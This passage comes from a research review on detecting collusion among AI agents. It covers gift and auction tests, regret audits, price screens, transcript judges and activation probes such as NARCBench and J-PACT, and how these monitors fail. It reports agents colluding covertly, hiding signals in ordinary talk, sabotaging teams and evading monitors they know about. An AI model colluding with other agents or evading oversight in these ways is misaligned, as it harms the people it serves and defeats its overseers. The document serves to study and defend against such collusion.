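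Many platforms cannot choose their games so freely. Xu and colleagues also designed a version that uses auctions, which reveal less because each has only one winner. With 1,000 agents and no coalition larger than five, it needs about 67 rounds.

The method assumes that partners share their winnings completely. In the basic choice, an agent makes the gift only if it values its partner's points at more than half as much as its own. That choice would expose the poker colluders, which valued a partner's winnings at 90% of their own, but it would miss partners that used a weight of 40%. Making the gift worth 10 points instead of 2 would expose them too. The larger gift would also tempt agents that are merely generous, so an operator should check whether the agents that make it give just as readily to strangers.

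The method can also miss a one-sided coalition, in which an agent sacrifices its own points for a leader that gives nothing back, as the Southampton helpers did. Only the higher-numbered agent in each pair can make a gift, so the method misses the coalition if that agent is the leader. Testing each pair in both directions would solve this. Colluders that recognise the test are harder to catch, because they can stay hidden by refusing a gift that would have earned them only 1 point.

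### Combining signals from agents run by different organisations

On a shared platform, an overseer may be unable to look inside the agents or change what they are doing. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for this situation that combines five kinds of evidence:

- the mutual information between agents' outputs and an outcome, such as who wins an auction, over repeated runs;
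- whether the link between agents and outcomes disappears when the overseer shuffles the agents' identities;
- differences between the agents' wording and normal wording in the same setting;
- the timing and frequency of messages and actions;
- the order in which agents use their tools, and the inputs they give them.

A classifier combines these signals into one score. To limit false alarms to 1%, the overseer sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of known innocent cases exceed. This works only if the innocent cases resemble the agents the overseer is monitoring, so a new version of a model may require a new threshold.

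The detector has no measured error rates. Ghanem labels all the detection figures in the paper as illustrative placeholders for future experiments. The paper does include a mathematical limit that applies to any detector with the same evidence:

recall ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2).

Here ε is the relative entropy between innocent and collusive behaviour, a measure of how different the two look to the overseer. If ε is 0.005, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of collusive cases.

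More evidence raises this limit. If the overseer collects 100 independent observations, each with an ε of 0.005, the total is 0.5 and the limit on recall rises to 51%. An actual detector may do much worse. Colluders usually have to change the results to profit, so an overseer that can see those results may eventually notice, though a coalition that takes only a little at a time can delay detection for a long time.

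### Comparing a coalition's regret with that of outsiders

When agents share a task, an auditor can check whether some of them gain by making the others worse off. Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's external regret, the reward it missed by not choosing its best response. The coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

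Suppose six agents divide up software tasks, and the auditor suspects two of them. If the suspects have regrets of 1 and 3, their average is 2. If the other four have regrets of 4, 5, 5 and 6, their average is 5. The coalition advantage is the difference between these averages, 3.

This measure can reveal collusion that an auditor would miss by monitoring only the team's score. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, agents run hospital departments, and one agent controls the shared supplies. Coalitions that included the supply agent and pursued their own reward had a low regret of 0.02 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole system's regret was 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as without collusion.

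The opposite happened when Nakamura and colleagues told the coalition to damage the team even at its own expense. The system's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30, but the coalition did badly too. An auditor who measured only the coalition's advantage could miss this kind of sabotage, and so needs to measure the system's regret as well.

#### Do models collude without being told to?

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether agents collude when given only the opportunity. They gave two randomly chosen agents in a team a private channel, without suggesting that they use it to collude, and compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. The private channel increased the coalition advantage in 11 of 19 models.

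An increase in 11 models is weak evidence of collusion. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more models about 32% of the time. When Nakamura and colleagues told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

The paper's own significance tests lead to the same conclusion. They also cover messages, which another language model rated from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion:

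| Effect of the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 | 0.248 |
| Message rating | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 | 0.00002 |

The private channel made the agents' messages look more collusive, but it did not reliably help them at the others' expense. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the effect mainly as attempted collusion. Even that description may be too strong, because in one of their examples an agent uses the private channel to suggest dividing up tasks so that none is done twice, which is what the team needs.

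One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant effect on actions. Nakamura and colleagues tested it with 50 random seeds instead of 10, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (p = 0.02). They had chosen it because it showed a large effect in the first test, and the 50 seeds appear to include the original 10. The result justifies a fresh test of this model, but it doesn't show that models in general collude unprompted.

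#### Why messages and actions disagree

Models whose messages looked more collusive did not tend to gain a larger advantage. The correlation across the 19 models was −0.24 without instructions to collude and −0.14 with them, and neither differed significantly from zero.

Unreliable ratings from the model could explain part of this. Nakamura and colleagues compared its ratings of 36 conversations with those of three people. On two of the three questions, the model agreed with the human consensus about as well as a person did. On the question about influencing agents on other channels, its rank correlation with the consensus was 0.42, compared with 0.66 for a person, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

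Attempts to collude can also backfire. In some tests with software tasks, the coalition tried to steer other agents by claiming authority or offering favours. This sometimes made the coalition's own regret more than two and a half times as high, because both colluders then picked the same task. Rating the messages would identify this as collusion, while measuring regret would show that it had failed.

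Another limit of the audit is that two agents with a private channel may do better simply because they can exchange more information than the others. The auditor must also know which agents to suspect. A team of six has 15 possible pairs, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor that tested them all would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Nakamura and colleagues also tested ways to prevent collusion, such as monitoring the private channel.

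### Screening bids and prices

Rival sellers don't have a common score, but their bids and prices are often public. Suppose several builders compete for a road contract. An honest bid should depend on the builder's costs, so a firm with idle machines near the site will tend to bid less. If a cartel has already chosen the winner, its other members only have to bid more than the winner, and their bids may have little to do with their costs. Investigators can screen bids for this pattern. Mazrooei and colleagues note that economists have identified collusive bids in real auctions, but that doing so seems to require adapting the method to each market.

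A price screen looks for prices that are unusually high or stable, or that move together. Prices can be high without benefiting the sellers, as in Lee's all-GPT market. A screen can also miss collusion. In Lee's experiment, a screen that flagged average prices above 1.69, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, would have missed the market where two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers charged 1.56 and captured about a third of the possible gain from collusion.

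Stable prices are equally ambiguous evidence of collusion, because sellers in a perfectly competitive market have no reason to change prices while costs and demand stay the same.

*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) proposes a more general test. A regulator checks whether the agents' actions could have come from a competitive equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as it can to the others. The regulator uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, and need not assume a particular kind of payoff. But agents may fail the test without colluding, for example because they are still learning or make mistakes.

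### Retraining one of the sellers

If sellers are keeping prices high together, one of them can often gain by betraying the others. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) uses this to test pricing algorithms for collusion, by retraining one algorithm while the others keep their current strategies. In the simulations, the retrained algorithm learned to exploit its rivals if they had been colluding, but could not improve its profits if they had been competing.

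In Lee's market, for example, a seller could earn much more by undercutting rivals that kept charging the monopoly price, while no such gain was available under competition. If rivals retaliate, the retrained algorithm has to learn to plan for their response, which is more complex than learning a single price cut.

Courthoud acknowledges that the test is impractical in a real market, because retraining is expensive and the tester would have to keep every other algorithm fixed in the meantime. Courthoud also developed a version that retrains the algorithm on one firm's recent data. These data show how rivals have been responding, so the tester does not need access to the rivals' algorithms. In simulations, this version also distinguished collusion from competition. The data must include enough price changes, because if all sellers have charged the same price for months, the record does not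 show how they would respond to a cut.

Courthoud's test may also miss strong collusion, in which no member can gain by leaving. If two shops' algorithms fix prices by playing tit-for-tat, retraining one would not reveal a better strategy, because the other would punish any price cut. The test can detect collusion only when the algorithms' punishments are too weak or too predictable to prevent exploitation.

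Testing for collusion by retraining one agent and checking whether its profits rise can also produce false alarms. Lee's GPT sellers set prices so high that any of them could have earned more by charging less. Retraining one would therefore have increased its profits and suggested collusion, even though the sellers were not benefiting from the high prices.

### High prices without threats

Since punishment often keeps collusion stable, a regulator might try to ban algorithms that can retaliate. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested that, in a simple simulated market, a seller's algorithm should not be allowed to base its price on its rivals' past prices. Courthoud tested this by letting algorithms see only their own past prices. They still learned to keep prices high, by punishing themselves. If an algorithm cut its price, its own strategy led it to earn less afterwards, so it learned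 not to cut.

Prices can even stay high without any punishment. Suppose two sellers have no costs, charge whole numbers of dollars and compete each day for one customer, who pays up to $10 and buys from the cheaper seller. If both tried to undercut each other, the price would fall to about $1. Now suppose seller B charges $5 on half of all days and $10 on the others, chosen at random, whatever seller A does. Seller A has two main options:

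- charge $4, make a sale every day and earn $4 a day;
- charge $9, make a sale only when B charges $10 and earn $4.50 a day on average.

Seller A does best by charging $9. Seller B then makes a sale on the other days and earns $2.50 a day on average, while the customer pays an average of $7. Seller A is only maximising its own profit, and seller B ignores everything seller A does, so neither threatens the other.

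Retraining gives contradictory results here. Retraining seller A changes nothing, because A has already found its best response. If seller B is retrained while A keeps charging $9, B learns to charge $8 and earns much more, which looks like evidence of collusion. In a real market that gain would not last, because A would learn to charge $7. A search for threats would find nothing in either algorithm, although the customer pays about seven times the competitive price.

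## Reading messages and model activations for signs of collusion

When agents' actions could be collusive or innocent, an overseer can look for more evidence in their messages. If it runs the models itself, it can also examine their activations, which colluders may find harder to control than their words. Several activation-based detectors separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly in tests, but recent experiments suggest that these detectors mostly recognise agents that were told to collude, including agents that refuse.

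### Language models as transcript judges

A transcript judge is a language model that reads a conversation and decides whether the agents are colluding. Rose and colleagues tried two judges on 40 blackjack games with four players each. In half of the games, two players were secretly partners. One kept track of the cards and let the other know, through ordinary table talk, when to raise its bets. The results depended heavily on how much help the judge had:

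| Judge | Help | Collusive games flagged (of 20) | Innocent games flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples from similar games | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples of colluding committees | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
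| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples from similar games | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of colluding committees | 11 | 0 |

Without examples from similar games, Qwen missed almost all the collusion and Claude flagged every game, so neither was useful. Claude made no mistakes once it had such examples, but an overseer has them only if it already knows what kind of collusion to expect. The test also included only 20 innocent games, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 14% of innocent games would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20.

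Agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss them. Agents may also coordinate without saying so. Rose and colleagues studied two agents that had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, by the study's measure. Rose and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the agents' stated reasons and later reflections for talk of collusion, and found only 2 such statements in those 229 rounds. They acknowledge that some agents may have judged badly and so had no plan to mention.

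In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found much more evidence in the text of published episodes from the study that introduced this environment. A simple classifier based on which words the agents used reached an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly in their channel. The two results come from different runs and different parts of the record, so an overseer should read every channel before concluding that the agents did not discuss collusion. Talk of collusion does not prove that it happened, since the agents Nakamura and colleagues audited often failed to carry out their plans.

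### Scoring each agent with a probe

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether activations reveal collusion that a transcript does not. Its main part has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, hiring and finance. Four agents discuss two options and vote. In the collusive version of each scenario, two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option, and a private channel in which to plan. The detector works as follows:

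1. Record each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, using five layers in the middle of the network.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the colluders' activations from those of the honest committee members. Its weights define a direction d in the space of possible activations.
3. Score a new agent by how far its activations z lie along that direction: s = z · d.
4. Combine the agents' scores into one score for the group, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

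Some agents did not follow their instructions to collude, so Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders coordinated and voted for the option they were meant to push.

Probes are relatively cheap and simple to run, according to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, but they require access to a model's activations. Developers have that access for their own models, and anyone can get it for a model whose weights they can download and run. An outside overseer of a closed model has to rely on the company that runs it.

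### Combining the scores when the colluders are unknown

The overseer usually does not know which agents are colluding or how many. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and eight can form 247. HELIOS, the framework behind NARCBench, treats detection as a statistical test of whether any such group is colluding.

Two simple ways to combine the scores are to take the highest one, or to subtract the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two. They can disagree:

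| Scores of the four agents | Highest score | Top two minus bottom two |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.7, 0.2, −0.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.25 |

The highest score is the same in all three rows, even though the first suggests a pair of colluders, the second suggests one unusual agent, and the third suggests a whole group that stands out. The difference between the top and bottom pairs' scores works well in the first case but is almost zero in the third.

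Rose and colleagues tried three other methods. One trains a classifier on the average and spread of the four scores. Another sorts the agents by score and trains a classifier on their full activations. The third measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the probe, in case hidden communication changes how they process the conversation.

If the overseer knew exactly which agents might be colluding and how their scores would look, there would be a best test. It would compare the probability of the observed scores under collusion with their probability under innocence, and no other test with the same false-alarm rate would have higher recall. With an unknown group, the overseer can use the group that best explains the scores:

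Λ(x) = max over groups G of p_G(x) / p₀(x),

where p_G is the probability of the scores x if group G is colluding and p₀ is their probability if nobody is. It can also average this ratio over all groups. Neither choice is always better, and Rose and colleagues know of no test that is. The same problem arises over time. If an agent colludes rarely but gives a very strong signal when it does, the best evidence is its highest score. If it colludes constantly but gives a weak signal, its average score is more informative.

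Subtracting the bottom two scores from the top two assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman use a method that allows for any number. For each possible group C, it calculates

(average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/number in C + 1/number outside C)

and picks the group with the highest result. For the first row of the table, the result is 1.39 for the top agent alone, 2.00 for the top two and 1.50 for the top three, so the method names the top two. The overseer does not have to try every group, because the best group of any given size always consists of the agents with the highest scores.

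HELIOS also includes a way to monitor a conversation as it happens. The overseer starts with an evidence total of 1, multiplies it each round by a number that is large when the scores look collusive, and raises an alarm if the total reaches 100. If this number averages no more than 1 among innocent groups, the chance of ever flagging an innocent group is at most 1%. If a group's scores triple the total each round, the alarm goes off in the fifth round. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this on real agents, and the guarantee depends on knowing how innocent groups score.

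### Results on new tasks

All four models Rose and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees from fields the probe had not seen. A harder test was to train the probes on committees and use them on six other kinds of work: code review, software deployment, stock recommendations, a shared knowledge base, research reports and news articles. The average AUROCs were:

| Group score | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
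|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Top two minus bottom two | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Average and spread of scores | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sorted activations | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

(The results for GPT-OSS cover only three kinds of work, because its attempts at collusion in the others all ended in refusal or failed Rose and colleagues' checks.)

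Measuring the similarity of activations was the worst method for three models and the best for GPT-OSS. In blackjack, the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00, but the method that subtracts the bottom two scores from the top two scored only 0.40 for GPT-OSS, which is worse than guessing. Operators have to choose a method before knowing which one will work, so the best result for each model overstates the performance they can expect.

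Detection was also weaker at strict thresholds than these AUROCs suggest. On the six new kinds of work, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Collusion on these tasks was even harder to detect in larger groups, with AUROCs ranging from 0.42 to 0.74 for eight Qwen agents instead of four, although in blackjack they stayed at about 1.00.

The probes did worse again when nobody had told the agents to collude. In the environment where agents approved work they could not properly check, the method using sorted activations reached 0.73 and the similarity method reached 0.64. The other three methods, which use only the probe's scores, were between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than chance.

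Rose and colleagues also recreated part of the OpenAI incident, with a shared message board on which agents could ask for help and post solutions. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution, so these figures are very weak evidence. A probe trained on instructed collusion is therefore at best a weak detector of collusion that agents arrive at themselves.

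### Detecting collusion without labelled examples

A probe has to be trained on examples of collusion, and an overseer may not have examples of the kind that matters. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT, a method that needs no such examples. It looks for ideas that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group.

The method uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words that the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it writes them. J-PACT then takes these steps:

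1. Describe each agent's activations as a short list of words with positive weights, scaled to add up to 1.
2. For each word and each pair of agents, multiply the two agents' weights and take the square root. The result is high only if both agents give the word a high weight.
3. Subtract the average result for the pairs that combine one of these two agents with an outsider. If the answer is negative, count it as zero.
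4. Average the answers over the words the two agents share more strongly with each other, and over network layers and rounds of conversation. The group's score is that of its highest-scoring pair.

Suppose a word has weights of 0.16 and 0.09 for agents A and B, and 0.01 and 0 for C and D. A and B share the word with a strength of √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. The four pairs that match A or B with C or D have strengths of 0.04, 0.03, 0 and 0, which average 0.0175. Subtracting this average from 0.12 leaves about 0.10, which is what the word adds to the evidence against A and B. If the word had a weight of 0.09 for all four agents because it is part of the task, the subtraction would leave zero.

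Averaged over four models, the AUROCs were:

| | Supervised probe | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Six other kinds of work | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Blackjack | 0.999 | 0.991 |

J-PACT loses some accuracy on committees and does no better than chance on the other kinds of work. It assumes that honest agents have the same role, so that only colluders share unusual ideas. In a team with one programmer and three reviewers, two reviewers may share many ideas that the programmer does not. The tests on the other kinds of work also provided only one observation per agent. More observations helped on committees, where the AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three.

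J-PACT requires all the agents to run the same model, since otherwise their activations are not comparable. It also can't determine which of two pairs is colluding. If it compares agents A and B with agents C and D, it subtracts the same average from both pairs, and the honest pair may have the higher score. In 99% of the committee runs that J-PACT flagged, the pair it picked was either the colluding pair or the other two agents, compared with 33% for a random pick. An operator still needs some runs without collusion to set an alarm threshold.

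The words read from an agent's activations may help an investigator. In 86 of 100 colluders running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse was among the strongest before the agent replied, compared with 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. Molinari and Bettineschi chose these words partly because they were common among the colluders, which probably exaggerates the difference.

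The words seem to reflect information that the model uses. In blackjack, the partner that placed the large bets mistook an unfavourable deck for a favourable one in 2% of cases. This rose to 57% after Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the two corresponding concepts in the partner's activations. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

### Agents that refuse to collude

In all of these committee tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. A detector could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instruction, without any information about what the agent had decided. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding refusers, agents that receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders but decline.

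The experiments included 2,500 committee discussions among three to eight agents, using NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios, and 1,476 discussions about whether to approve a change to a computer program. Besides colluders, the discussions included agents that worked together privately for an honest reason or openly preferred the option the colluders were pushing.

A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing.

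In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Mohsin and Rahman also tested the approach of AcMAS, a detector from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026). AcMAS averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. In its original tests, on agents with harmful prompts or corrupted messages, it reached an F1 score of 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked independently. (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents cooperating honestly in private, but only 19% of ordinary agents.

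Including refusers and other innocent agents in the training data seemed to solve the problem. The resulting probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence that said they had declined, and the probe could have learned to look for it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, and scored the same public messages again:

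| Model and task | AUROC with the instruction | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, committees | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B, code review | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, committees | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, committees | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so the probe lost most of its apparent ability with Qwen3-14B on committees. On code review and with the other two models, it lost about 40% to 50% of its advantage over guessing. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the probe was not trained on activations from agents that wrote like colluders without being given the instruction.

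A second test avoids this problem by leaving the prompts unchanged. In some groups, agents that were instructed to collude neither made a private deal nor voted for the target option. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe still flagged 59% of these groups, compared with 90% of the groups that acted on the instruction and 5% of the groups with agents that refused. The agents' behavior therefore had some effect on the score, but receiving the instruction was often enough to trigger an alarm.

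Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of error by varying the wording of the instructions and giving all agents the same final question. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should have. But no honest agent had been instructed to collude, so these checks could not show whether the main probe was responding to that instruction.

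The criticism also matters for blackjack, although Mohsin and Rahman did not test it there. The colluding players' prompts described their partnership and affected the activations that the probe measured, but the transcript judges never saw those prompts. The probe's near-perfect result therefore does not show that it detected the hidden signals. J-PACT has not been tested on refusers either. A colluding pair shares both an instruction and a plan that the rest of its group lacks, so J-PACT may be detecting only the instruction.

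An overseer that can read an agent's prompts can find instructions directly, but a detector of instructions can still be useful when the overseer cannot see them, for example because an attacker has slipped one into the agent's input.

Even for this purpose, the probe becomes less reliable when agents know about it or try to evade it. With the threshold unchanged, recall fell from 87% to 71% when the agents knew their activations were being monitored, and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade detection. Recall fell mostly because the probe's scores were lower overall, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

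### Tests that reveal the outcome

A detector can also look better than it is if the test includes the result of the collusion. On a committee, collusion succeeds when the colluders vote for their chosen option. Mohsin and Rahman tested a rule that flags any group with a vote for that option. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 when applied after the vote but could detect nothing before it. Two language-model judges also did worse before the vote, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it.

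To prevent harm, an overseer needs to detect collusion before the vote. It also needs to catch attempts that would have failed. A test limited to successful collusion leaves these out, and only 412 of the 1,000 attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's study succeeded.

Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's committee tests have this flaw. The current version of NARCBench's paper is unclear about when activations are measured. One passage describes measuring them during the three rounds of discussion, and another describes measuring them when the agents give their final recommendations. Either way, the tests leave out unsuccessful attempts.

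### How much evidence the messages contain

Comparisons between activation probes and text monitors are misleading if the text contains little evidence of collusion. Researchers often conclude from these comparisons that probes detect collusion better, but in 57% of Mohsin and Rahman's committee attempts and 52% of their code review attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote.

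Mohsin and Rahman estimated how much a reader could learn from the messages by having a language model label which option each one supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of 60 sampled messages. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier caught 5% of committee attempts, while their best probe caught 86%. When no colluder had argued for the target in public, the classifier caught none and the probe caught 77%. The probe's advantage came largely from the instruction, which a reader of the public messages could not see.

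Mohsin and Rahman treat the classifier's result as an upper limit for text monitors, but one of their transcript judges exceeded it, catching 25% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, five times as many as the classifier. The agents' wording or arguments must therefore contain some evidence beyond the option they support. The attempts that left no public argument were also less dangerous on average, making up only 19% of the successful ones.

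### Decisions and goals without an instruction

To look for signs of the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them they could choose whether to do so. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. All had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups could not succeed by recognising the instruction.

On new scenarios, this probe separated agents that clearly joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. It separated the original colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, and with an AUROC of 0.73 after Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages. The activations therefore contain some information about what an agent has chosen to do. However, without the instruction, the agents differ only in what they write, so part of the 0.73 may come from the content of their messages.

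This probe is not yet a practical monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught 45% of committee attempts, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that cooperated honestly in private, so it may respond more to whether an agent has made a private agreement than to whether the agreement is harmful.

Mohsin and Rahman then tested agents that had learned to collude through training, without being instructed to. They trained one copy of the model on replies from colluders and another on replies from honest agents. In a pilot test, the first copy voted for the target option 96% of the time, and the second never did.

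The probe that had mostly recognised instructions separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices reached 0.928. Readers of the public messages reached only 0.76 and 0.81. The first probe still reached 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target, so it was detecting more than an openly stated preference.

The probe worked much less well as an alarm. With the threshold from the earlier tests, it flagged every group with the colluding copy, but also 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% of groups with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have responded to another effect of training on colluders' replies, such as writing style.

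Mohsin and Rahman think that the probes mainly detect an active goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. A further experiment partly supports this. When they removed the probe's direction from the colluders' activations, the success rate of collusion attempts fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. But adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction seems to contribute to collusion, but it is not enough on its own to make the model decide to collude.

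### Checking a collusion detector

Mohsin and Rahman's controls can be used as a procedure for testing any detector of collusion, and several of them work for text monitors as well as for probes:

1. Score every attempt before its outcome is known, including attempts that fail. If the detector works only afterwards, it may just be reading the result.
2. Try a simple model that uses only message length, speaking order, the number of messages and group size. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, such a model separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but it scored only 0.54 against refusers.
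3. Include agents that receive the instruction and refuse it. If the detector flags them as often as colluders, it is probably detecting the instruction.
4. Remove the instruction and score the same messages again. A large drop suggests that the detector depends on it, although the change may also confuse the detector.
5. Give agents identical prompts and let them choose. Compare those that join with those that refuse.
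6. Train a collusive goal into one copy of the model and train another copy on honest behaviour. A detector that only recognises instructions will not be able to separate them.
7. Before comparing a probe with text monitors, measure how much evidence the public messages contain.
8. Report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with margins of error. This takes thousands of innocent cases: even with 3,894, a rate of 0.1% allows only about four false alarms.
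9. Check the threshold on new wording and new tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between committees and code review, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

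## Choosing a strategy to suit the other agent

An agent that is a player can respond to a suspicious opponent by changing its own strategy. An adaptive agent keeps an estimate of the opponent's strategy, picks a reply that suits the estimate, and watches for signs that the strategy has changed. Some of its replies will be wrong until the estimate is good, so it loses points while adapting.

### The price of finding out

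Suppose an agent is about to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an unknown opponent. It can defect throughout, or it can open with tit-for-tat and see what happens. Its totals would be:

| | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Compared with always defecting, opening with tit-for-tat in a ten-round match loses 1 point against a defector and gains 16 against a reciprocator. If these are the only two kinds of opponent, tit-for-tat has the higher expected score when more than 1 opponent in 17 reciprocates. This threshold falls in longer matches, because the possible gain is 2n − 4 points over n rounds while the possible loss stays at 1. It is 1 in 3 for three rounds and 1 in 397 for 200 rounds.

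An agent playing tit-for-tat never learns whether a cooperative opponent would retaliate, because it never defects first. It could test this by defecting in round two and cooperating again in round three. A tit-for-tat opponent retaliates once, so the agent loses 1 point by testing. An unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate, and an agent that then defects in the last seven rounds finishes with 46 points instead of 30. But a grim trigger opponent defects in every round after the test, which leaves the agent with at most 15. The test is a poor choice if many opponents are unforgiving, and it is pointless if the agent's operator wants it to play fairly, because the result is useful only for exploiting the opponent.

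### Measuring how cooperative an opponent is

In the prisoner's dilemma, each move is plainly cooperative or not, but in more complex games an agent has to judge its opponent from a long series of small actions. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) presents an agent that does this in two simple video games. In Fruit Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. In Apple-Pear, one player prefers apples and the other pears, but a greedy player takes both.

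Wang and colleagues first trained a cooperative strategy and a defecting one, by varying how much the learner valued each player's reward. They mixed the two to get everything in between:

mixed strategy = w × cooperative strategy + (1 − w) × defecting strategy,

where w is the degree of cooperation, from 0 to 1. They then trained a neural network to recognise the two original strategies from a sequence of game screens. The network had seen only the extremes, but when players used mixtures, its output rose almost in a straight line with the true value of w.

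During play, the agent combines each new reading from the network with its previous estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest reading.

A small α protects the agent from overreacting to one bad reading. The agent then plays slightly more cooperatively than it thinks its opponent does. It loses little if the opponent is a defector, and if the opponent follows the same rule, each leads the other to cooperate more. Two copies of the agent that started out defecting reached full cooperation in both games.

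Wang and colleagues also tested the agent against opponents that switched between full cooperation and full defection on a fixed schedule. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected. Neither comparison shows that adapting was best for the agent itself. Always defecting would probably have earned it more, because reciprocity benefits a player only when the other player responds to it, and these opponents followed their schedule whatever the agent did.

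The agent can also overestimate how cooperative another player is. In Apple-Pear, both cooperative and greedy players take their favourite fruit when they are next to it, so a greedy player can look cooperative. This mistake helped two copies of the agent start cooperating within a few episodes, but an exploitative opponent could benefit from it too.

### Opponents that are also adapting

Wang and colleagues' switching opponents did not try to predict the agent. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, designed an agent called Bayes-ToMoP for opponents that do. (The "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe.) It works as follows:

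1. Before play, list the strategies the opponent might use, train a best reply to each, and record how well every reply scores against every strategy.
2. After each episode, use the score to update the probability of each opponent strategy by Bayes' rule. The agent needs to know both players' scores but not the opponent's moves.
3. Estimate what the opponent believes about the agent, and predict which strategy it would choose in response.
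4. Give this prediction a weight c, and give the probabilities from step 2 a weight of 1 − c.
5. Choose the most promising reply. Increase c if the agent's win rate is rising and reduce it if the win rate is falling.

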